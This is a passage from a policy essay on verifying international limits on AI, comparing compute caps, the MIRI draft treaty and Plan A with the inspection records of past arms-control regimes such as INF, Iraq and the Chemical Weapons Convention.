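AI as a whole belongs in the dead zone on these criteria. Armies and civilian firms run much the same models on the same chips. A treaty that limited "military AI" would require inspectors to determine what a piece of software is for, even though its users could repurpose it in an afternoon.

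Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by limiting one component of AI for everybody. If a treaty capped all large training runs, inspectors would need to know how large a run was, but not whether it was military. The hardware is also easier to identify than the software. Scher and colleagues note that today's AI chips have unusually large high-bandwidth memory and specialised parts for multiplying matrices, and that a few companies dominate their production. But a general cap also restricts civilian developers, and inspectors would still be entering buildings that hold other people's data.

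### What a treaty could count

An advantage of limiting training compute is that the limit can apply before a dangerous model exists. A developer can estimate the operations in advance, and the largest runs need thousands of expensive chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such a limit. A cap limits progress that comes from scale, but not progress from better algorithms, distillation, or letting a finished model work longer on each question.

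A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers as spending on training rises. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. A regime designed to supervise a few laboratories would then have to supervise many more.

A state's stock of AI chips is the closest equivalent in AI to battleship tonnage. Limiting it slows breakout, because a state that abandons the agreement must first build or buy more chips. But a chip count doesn't show how the chips are used, and it may be wrong from the start. Isabel Juniewicz estimates, in work listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (a powerful Nvidia AI chip) into China through 2025. Her median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a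 third of the country's computing power.

Consumer hardware is another gap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers a boom so large that one actor could gather the equivalent of 5–10% of all 2026 consumer hardware without raising alarm. If consumer production approaches about twice today's level, it suggests tradable quotas, redesigning consumer chips to make them useless for training AI, or both.

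A limit on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, comes closest to addressing the real concern. Better algorithms do not weaken it, because it applies to what a model can do and not to the inputs used to train it. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. The parties would also have to agree on the tests, and a model that passes may become more capable once someone gives it better tools.

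Rules on particular uses of AI leave most of the civilian economy unaffected. Bessent reported one such understanding between Trump and Xi, that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. Diplomats have also spent years discussing rules on autonomous weapons, and an older protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Such limits can prevent a known harm, but they do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control during training. Violations may also go undetected until a war, since a drone with a human operator can look just like one without.

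Automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI, is a newer candidate for limits. It could worsen the commitment problem by turning a small lead into a large one within months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes thresholds for this activity. A developer that exceeded one would have an incentive to move computing power and staff into serving users or making further automation safer. Such a limit would be hard to audit because AI researchers use the same coding tools as other programmers, and it would not cover ordinary criminals who misuse existing models.

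### The MIRI draft

The most detailed draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits several of these things at once. MIRI regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades.

One draft agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP, since developers have openly released many of those models and nobody can recall them. Runs of up to 10²² FLOP are unrestricted. Larger runs within these limits need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the runs use only techniques on an approved list.

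Companies already exceed these limits. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 50 to 100 existing models had passed the draft's upper limit. Scher and colleagues call the figures best guesses, and set them low because nobody knows where the danger begins and because later algorithms will do more with the same compute.

The hardware limits follow from the training limits. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty's start. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone using undeclared chips could therefore complete a small training run, but a banned one would be very slow. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and the two leading powers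 could cap annual production.

Many of the draft's provisions are meant to prevent the kinds of evasion that undid the naval limits. Developers can save computing power by using less precise numbers, so the draft counts either the total operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. It counts separate racks as one cluster if fast connections link them, and it limits memory as well as speed. Any unauthorised development that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove intent.

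The draft agreement could allow exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and companies could keep running existing models. They would probably compete through prompting and other methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, since the draft does not restrict these. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up America's lead, and they say the political will for it does not exist.

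### How a compute cap erodes

Better algorithms weaken a compute cap over time, much as multiple warheads weakened SALT I's limits on missile launchers. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability, a fixed cap allows three times as much "effective compute" after one year, nine times as much after two and 27 times as much after three. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the cap allows 216 times as much after three years.

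| Yearly improvement | Effective compute after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Where a 10²⁴ FLOP cap must be after 3 years to keep its original effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 6 times | 19 times | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 3 times | 27 times | 243 times | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6 times | 6 times | 216 times | 7,776 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of between about 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 analysis of benchmark scores that Ho also worked on, produced higher estimates that were broadly consistent with the earlier ones. A rate of six times a year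 is therefore fast but plausible.

Even a correct average could mislead negotiators, because progress comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

Barnett (2025), a co-author of the MIRI draft, concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even though researchers need compute to test ideas. He catalogued 36 innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimated how much compute each had taken to develop, and considered caps as strict as eight H100s or the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The limited effect of caps on research explains why the MIRI draft also bans some research, a far more intrusive measure than counting chips. Finke (2026), in *International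 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects AI to keep improving under a cap because of better algorithms and data.

The alternative is to keep lowering the cap. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could change the thresholds at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either could keep an outdated limit in place. If the cap instead fell each year unless both governments agreed to stop it, a deadlock would leave the stricter limit in force. Such a schedule would need regular evidence about the real rate of progress, which monitored training runs could provide.

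If a treaty keeps lowering its compute cap, the cap will eventually cover ordinary computers. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the draft's 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single H100 after three years to have the same effect. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the limit would have to fall to about a fourteenth of an H100. Lowering the cap can therefore keep a treaty effective for some years, but it cannot make compute a permanent measure of danger.

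### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different answer in July 2026. Its scenario *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks superintelligence might otherwise arrive in 2030. It calls the deal Plan A and says it is not predicting that the deal will happen.

The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that both could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would keep training and selling AI, but both countries would cap its capabilities and raise the cap at the same time and rate. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the countries make their agreement in 2029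 and pause in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts. They would then spend about five years using those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

Plan A moves faster than the MIRI draft because it assumes that any deal will weaken with age. Governments may fall out, the hidden 1.5% of chips may eventually produce something dangerous, and better algorithms may make dangerous training possible on a university's computers. The scenario also gives the country that is behind an equal ceiling, which avoids the grievance over unequal limits that drove Japan out of the naval treaties. The equal ceiling makes the plan more attractive to Beijing but harder to win support for in Washington.

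One of Plan A's supporters explains in *Additional research for Plan A*, an online discussion, that the plan deliberately expands computing power and heavily limits algorithmic progress, because new algorithms could leak to secret projects and data centres could not. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that this makes a breakdown more dangerous. If the plan collapsed, developers could restart software research with far more chips than they had when the deal began, and AI might improve too quickly for anyone to respond. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, concedes that even a well-managed slowdown might not help if it ignored this problem.

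In Gan's model, compute growth during a pause also shortens the response window, the time a state has to act on a rival's breakout. In his example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If compute doubles every six months during the pause, the catch-up time falls to less than six months after two years. The two countries would have reason to keep the agreement until about month 19, well short of Plan A's five years, although cheaper monitoring would extend this. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumptions taken partly from the AI Futures Project's own scenario.

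*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the further objection that Plan A explains at length how to make computing visible to both governments but contains no decision procedures. A moving ceiling needs such procedures more than a fixed cap does, because the parties have to agree again each time it rises. The plan requires the two governments to move together, so if they disagree about whether the next step is safe, the more cautious one could hold both back until the other decided the deal was no longer worth keeping.

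## Inspections and the secrets they expose

A limit on computing power does little unless each government can check that the other is complying. But inspectors counting chips may also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an AI race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason rivals so rarely limit their arms.

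The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse to open up to inspection. A state can always let its rival look wherever it likes. The rival would then notice cheating at once, and neither side would have to trust the other.

### Watching from outside

In their model, two states repeatedly divide something both want. The arming state could build new weapons, and the monitoring state tries to find out whether it is doing so. In each period, the monitoring state either offers a division or takes a costly action, such as a war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the arming state accepts the offer, it then decides whether to spend money on arming. If it arms successfully, it can demand a larger share later.

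Without a deal, the arming state arms, and its rival either accepts this or takes the costly action. Under a deal, the arming state holds back in return for a better share, which it loses if its rival catches it cheating. In a closed deal, the monitoring state relies only on its own satellites, spies and intercepted messages. In an open deal, the arming state also helps, for example by admitting inspectors.

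A closed deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[Wₙ − Vₚ].

The right side represents the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one period of secret effort succeeds, and k is the cost of that effort. Wₙ is the arming state's expected payoff from a conflict once it has the new weapons, and Vₚ is its payoff after its rival has caught and punished it. The difference between them is the reward for cheating. δ, a number below 1, reduces next period's payoffs because states value later gains less.

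The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose. S is the surplus, the total the two states save by avoiding arming and conflict, and the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A cheat loses the reward if the attempt succeeds (λ), because the new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the monitoring state detects it (τ(1 − λ)). Coe and Vaynman call the need for a high enough τ the transparency requirement.

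Suppose δ = 0.9, S = 2, k = 0.05 and the prize is 5. If λ = 0.1, the temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.40, and the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2 = 0.18 + 1.62τ. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the detection rate τ is at least 0.22 / 1.62, or about 14% a period. If λ = 0.3, the temptation is 1.30 and the expected loss is 0.54 + 1.26τ, so τ has to be at least about 60%.

| Chance that one period of cheating succeeds (λ) | Detection needed if the prize is 3 | Detection needed if the prize is 5 |
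|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 29% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 44% | No level is enough |

(The table holds S and the prize fixed to show the effect of speed. In the full model they can change along with λ.)

A fast-moving technology needs much closer monitoring than a slow one. Battleships took years to build, so naval powers could check one another's fleets without inspectors. A developer can train an AI model in months, and better algorithms let a hidden computing cluster of the same size do more each year. Monitoring that was adequate when two governments signed an AI agreement could become inadequate even if neither changed its behavior.

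More frequent checks help because λ is the chance that an effort succeeds between one check and the next. An effort with a 10% chance of success in a month has a 27% chance over three months. Reducing the gain from cheating also helps. Coe and Vaynman point out that capping a technically advanced state at a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than a complete ban, since a few hidden bombs would shift the balance less. By the same reasoning, a secret training run should give a state less advantage over a rival that is allowed strong AI than over one that has given it up.

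### When inspectors learn too much

The same calculation applies to an open deal, with a higher τ because inspectors see more than satellites do. If inspections reveal nothing else of military value, a deal is always possible in the model. The arming state can keep granting more access until detection is likely enough, even if it isn't certain. Access does it no harm in this case and the deal leaves it better off, so it has no reason to refuse.

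Coe and Vaynman stress that this is true however tempting the prize is. But their proof, in an online appendix, assumes that λ and k are small, so the monitoring state can react before much arming has happened. The bottom row of the table shows why this assumption matters. In the example, once λ passes about 0.41, even certain detection isn't enough, because the cheat is too likely to succeed before its rival can respond. Some forecasters expect automated AI research to move that quickly. If they are right, the time to respond could be too short for any inspection to support a deal.

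The trade-off arises when inspectors also learn other things, such as a rival's weak points. The monitoring state may then prefer attacking, or racing ahead, to keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman therefore add a security requirement that access must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns. If the transparency requirement calls for more access than the security requirement allows, no deal is possible. This is another commitment problem, since the monitoring state can't credibly promise to ignore what it has learned.

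Exposure also makes the transparency requirement harder to meet. Suppose that, in the example, inspections raised the monitoring state's expected payoff from conflict by 1 and left the other state's unchanged. The monitoring state would want more for keeping the peace, so the surplus S available as a reward would fall from 2 to 1. With λ = 0.1, the detection needed would rise from 14% to 38%. With λ = 0.3, no level of detection would be enough.

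The United States and China would each be both an arming state and a monitoring state. In the two-sided version of the model, a single surplus has to be large enough to give both states a reason not to cheat. If the two are identical and S is still 2, each has to detect cheating 38% of the time even when inspectors learn nothing extra. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, a mutual deal is impossible.

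The danger of exposing secrets depends on which ones are kept in the same place as the thing being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into bombs. To verify the first, inspectors would visit a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. To verify the second, they might have to search many military bases for a small activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing. Inspections are also safer for a state whose press already reports on its affairs and whose relevant sites belong to civilian firms.

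### Britain's empty cupboard

Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces as well as navies. Outside observers couldn't verify these limits, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers and conscription let a country expand its army at short notice. Inspectors could have verified them. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and British and French officials thought the supervision had worked.

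Britain would not accept the same treatment. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might find out how far its stocks of war material had run down, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers were particularly worried about France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack and might stop believing in it if it learned of the shortages.

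### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Resolution 687 tied the lifting of sanctions to disarmament and placed the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to declare its programmes in full. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verified the declarations.

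Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from American intelligence before the 1991 Gulf War. Afterwards it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Even so, the inspectors eliminated most of the prohibited capabilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

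Iraq nevertheless went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the risk that inspections posed to Saddam's personal security. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so anyone who investigated the concealment would learn about his protection.

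Saddam had good reason to worry. The United States was helping his opponents at home to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

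Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. No inspectors worked in Iraq between the end of 1998 and November 2002. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They based this almost entirely on presumption, since analysts expected a country practised in deception to leave little evidence. The United States invaded in March 2003.

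Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. Their claim that Iraq would have accepted inspections is well supported, but whether this would have prevented the war depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into a security school, which emphasises weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which holds that the United States invaded to preserve and extend its dominance. If the hegemony school is right, better inspections might have removed a justification for the war without preventing it.

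Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains Iraq's conduct differently. She argues that Iraq's leaders were stuck because revealing more made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, while continued denial kept the sanctions in place. In the model's terms, Iraq had little reason to expect its reward. She adds that the regime had principal-agent problems, meaning that subordinates didn't reliably do what its leaders wanted. These explanations are compatible with fear for Saddam's safety, although that fear better explains which sites Iraq kept closed to inspectors.

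### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a cleaner comparison, because the same two superpowers negotiated over the same missiles twice. The Soviet SS-20 threatened Western Europe, and the American Pershing II could strike the Soviet leadership with very little warning. Both missiles travelled on launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not keep count of them as they had of silos.

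In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, believing that inspectors would look for the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons. American officials eventually turned against the idea too, since Soviet inspectors could have asked to enter plants that worked on stealth technology and radar. According to Coe and Vaynman, critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because the Soviets could have demanded to see the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA advocated no on-site inspections at all.

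The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower scheme. One difficulty was that the Soviet Union made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same plant as the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages and travelled in sealed canisters. American engineers designed an X-ray device called CargoScan for the factory exit. It could tell the missiles apart by measuring the second stage, without anyone opening the canister. The Soviets were still nervous about it, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreed size.

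Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what military secrecy was protecting. In August 1986 the Politburo debated inspections of conventional forces. The chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe. The politicians had decided that the military was mostly hiding its own incompetence, and they outvoted him. By April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing more intrusive inspections than Washington wanted.

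The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post at the gates of one plant in each country. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, a total of 185. These inspections covered only listed sites, so the most sensitive installations stayed closed.

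The comparison supports the theory, but both the design of the inspections and the leadership in Moscow changed between the rounds. Coe and Vaynman treat both as changes in how severe the trade-off looked. A sceptic could reply that Gorbachev wanted an agreement and so chose to see the risks as small.

### Unsettled politics at home

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman gives political change a larger role than in her earlier work. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that agreements become more likely when a rival's domestic politics are unsettled, for example by a new leader or mass protests, because other governments can no longer be sure how the rival will behave.

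A state that is certain its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement. If it becomes less certain, it may risk one, but only with intensive monitoring. Vaynman calls this path "risking". The other path, "hedging", starts from friendlier relations. States that had restrained themselves informally become less sure of each other, so they put the arrangement in writing and add some light reporting. In both cases, uncertainty creates the opportunity for an agreement, and neither state has to believe that the other has reformed.

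In September 1987, with the INF talks stalled, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere about cooperating. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's difficulties, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Although neither government knew what the other would want a year later, they signed the treaty within three months.

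The statistical support goes back to Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, *Enemies in Agreement*, which used data on agreements from 1816 to 2007. It found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. These are correlations, and upheaval often comes with money troubles or lost wars, which are hard to control for fully. If the pattern holds for AI, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could create an opening for an agreement even before anyone knew what the new leader wanted. The two governments would still need a form of inspection that both could tolerate.

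### What else stands in the way

Earlier scholars, including Nancy Gallagher and Allan Krass, blamed domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic fights over verification are bitter only because inspections that verify compliance can also expose secrets. If inspections were harmless, governments could adopt whatever level satisfied their most suspicious hawks.

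This answer assumes that the hawks want to be satisfied, but the appendix contains evidence that some did not. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe on its own territory, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. A government that doesn't want an agreement can use a dispute over inspectors to avoid one, and the record of the talks will then look much as if the trade-off had been severe.

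States may also prefer to compete because they expect to win. James Cameron argues that American beliefs about nuclear superiority affected how willing Washington was to negotiate. John Maurer argues that Washington favoured limits on weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should want it at the lowest cost, so it should still prefer a favourable deal to an expensive race.

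That follows if both sides agree on who would win. The model assumes they do, since everything except the decision to arm is common knowledge. So it leaves out Fearon's problem of private information, which could still block an AI agreement however good the inspections.

The search for advantage also complicates one of the Cold War comparisons. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missile numbers, with inspections, but the talks failed. The SALT I agreement of 1972 succeeded without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to the arrival of spy satellites. But they note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in weapons. By 1972 it had caught up, which gave it a separate reason to accept limits.

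Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it doesn't mean the trade-off caused 40% of the spending. Their best evidence is what officials wrote in private at the time. In 1951, for example, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but also increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US".

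A government can also be mistaken about its own secrets, or guard them for reasons other than war. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that early Soviet leaders feared openness partly because it might make their own citizens doubt the system. Domestic politics can therefore also affect how open a government is willing to be.

### Inside an AI data centre

Coe and Vaynman's question about colocated secrets is difficult for AI because the most valuable secrets are on the machines that inspectors would check. The most obvious of these secrets are a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A spy who copies the weights has the model itself, whereas learning a missile's range still leaves the work of building the missile. A careless inspection could therefore give a rival the capability that the treaty was meant to limit. The weights are also easy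 to carry, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

Although algorithms are harder to steal whole, a developer can more easily reveal them by accident. To confirm the size of a training run, an inspector may ask for logs and code, which also show how the developer gets good results from its chips. A rival that learned these methods could do more with a small hidden cluster. This would raise its chance of cheating successfully, λ, and the agreement would then need even closer monitoring.

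Monitoring a military cluster could also expose secrets, because a sudden rise in activity might reveal that an operation was coming. Governments could exempt such sites from an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission, arguing that inspectors at the bases could have gathered targeting information and that Iran would probably have refused them. A military exemption would be more dangerous for AI, because an army could train a banned model on the chips in an exempt data centre, whereas it can't enrich much uranium without a recognisable plant.

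A treaty that counts chips in commercial buildings would expose much less than one that restricts algorithms or research. But if China declared all its advanced chips, even the serial numbers might help the United States trace and close smuggling routes.

During the Cold War, the United States usually asked for inspections and the more secretive Soviet Union refused. With AI, China might ask and the United States refuse, because American companies have the stronger models and so more to lose from a leak. The US government already treats distillation as an attack, even though it requires only a model's answers, so it would probably resist giving Chinese inspectors access to the weights.

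An international inspectorate could carry out the inspections and tell the parties only whether each was complying. Egel and Vaynman caution that every party would have to trust it both to catch violations and to keep secrets. UNSCOM lost that trust when a government with a stake in the inspections used UNSCOM's teams for espionage, and an AI inspectorate would be an even more attractive target. CargoScan is a more encouraging precedent because it limited what inspectors could learn. An equivalent for AI would have to measure a training run without showing anyone the weights or the code.

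## Chemical and biological weapons: a ban with inspectors and a ban without

A pesticide plant has much of the same equipment as a nerve-agent plant, and a fermenter that grows a vaccine strain can also grow anthrax. Two treaties ban the weapons but allow the civilian industries. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, sends inspectors into private factories, while the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors. Comparing the two helps show what inspectors add to a ban on a dual-use technology, and what persuades an industry to let them in.

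### How the chemical ban works

The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The definition also covers agents invented after negotiations ended in 1992. But inspectors can't measure purpose, so the convention also sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, which determine what companies must report.

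| Category | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin | A state may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses, usually in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol, found in inks | Plants report amounts above a threshold of between 1 kg and 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Plants report output above 30 tonnes a year |
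| Most other organic chemicals | Much of the industry's output | Plants report output above 200 tonnes a year, or less for some types |

National governments collect the figures and send them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors then visit some of the plants. The OPCW planned 200 of these visits in 2024, including 130 to plants in the last row of the table. It can also send samples to outside laboratories, which must take regular proficiency tests to stay in its network, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

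The schedules can fall behind. They have never included chlorine, which waterworks and factories use everywhere. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents late in the Cold War, but members did not add them to the schedules until 2019, the year after someone used one against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack. Using either substance as a weapon was illegal all along, but the schedules did not require anyone to declare it.

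### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine visits cover only declared plants, but any member may demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The United States proposed such inspections in 1984 but became less keen on them after the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987.

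Companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets, and armies had similar fears about their bases, so negotiators added rules on managed access, which let a host hide anything unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also have inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random, and insist that they test samples only for scheduled chemicals and the traces these leave behind. The OPCW's portable analysers have a "blinded" mode for this, in which the software compares a sample with a library of relevant substances and reports only the result of that comparison. Like the X-ray device at the Soviet missile plant, this lets inspectors check for what is banned without learning the factory's other secrets, though the analyser could miss a weapon that isn't in the library.

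No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never asked for one. The host can keep inspectors out of the site for four and a half days after they arrive in the country, and an inspection that found nothing would seem to clear the accused. The accuser would also have to reveal some of its intelligence to send inspectors to the right building, and it might face a challenge in return. Each year without a request makes the first one look more hostile. Masterson (2021), then at the Arms Control Association, urged members to set a precedent.

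Only member states, not the OPCW's staff, may start an investigation, as the organization's head reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). An AI agreement could have inspectors visit some undeclared sites chosen at random, so that no government had to accuse another.

### Seventy-two thousand tonnes

The destruction of declared stockpiles is the CWC's clearest success. Eight states declared chemical weapons, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. American workers destroyed the last of these weapons, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023). The work ran far past the final deadline of 2012, but inspectors were at the plants, so other members could see that it was continuing.

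The total includes only what states chose to declare. At the time, Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria were suspected of keeping undeclared stocks, according to *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023), an AFP report in The Malaysian Insight. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the convention.

### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The next month, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the CWC under pressure from Russia and the United States, which was threatening air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Other countries shipped the chemicals out during the civil war and destroyed them.

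Syrian forces continued their chemical attacks, using sarin at Latamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. A government that had given up all its sarin could still attack with chlorine, an ordinary industrial gas, which limits what any scheme based on lists of chemicals can prevent. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* also makes this point.

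The United States responded to the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma with air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead of launching the 2018 strikes. One target was the Barzah research centre, where OPCW inspectors had found no banned activity the year before. A challenge inspection might have added little, though, because a special 2013 decision already let members send inspectors to suspected sites in Syria.

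The OPCW's response took years. In 2018, after Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation with the UN, members voted to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its declaration, and Syria did neither. The following April, members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Assad still disclosed nothing that satisfied the inspectors.

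The inspectors never accepted Assad's declaration as complete. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the new government let the inspectors search. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026) reports that they had information about more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared, and that in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian munitions since 2014 (AFP, *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*, Hindustan Times).

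By then Syria had regained its vote. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete everything the Council had demanded first, which it still had not done in May 2026. But members had already loosened that condition in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which adds that the decision sets no precedent. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July, according to Taha (2026) in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

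Inspectors could tell that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete, and their refusal to certify it kept the case open for 12 years. But they could not make Assad hand over the rest, and the sites stayed closed until a new government opened them.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

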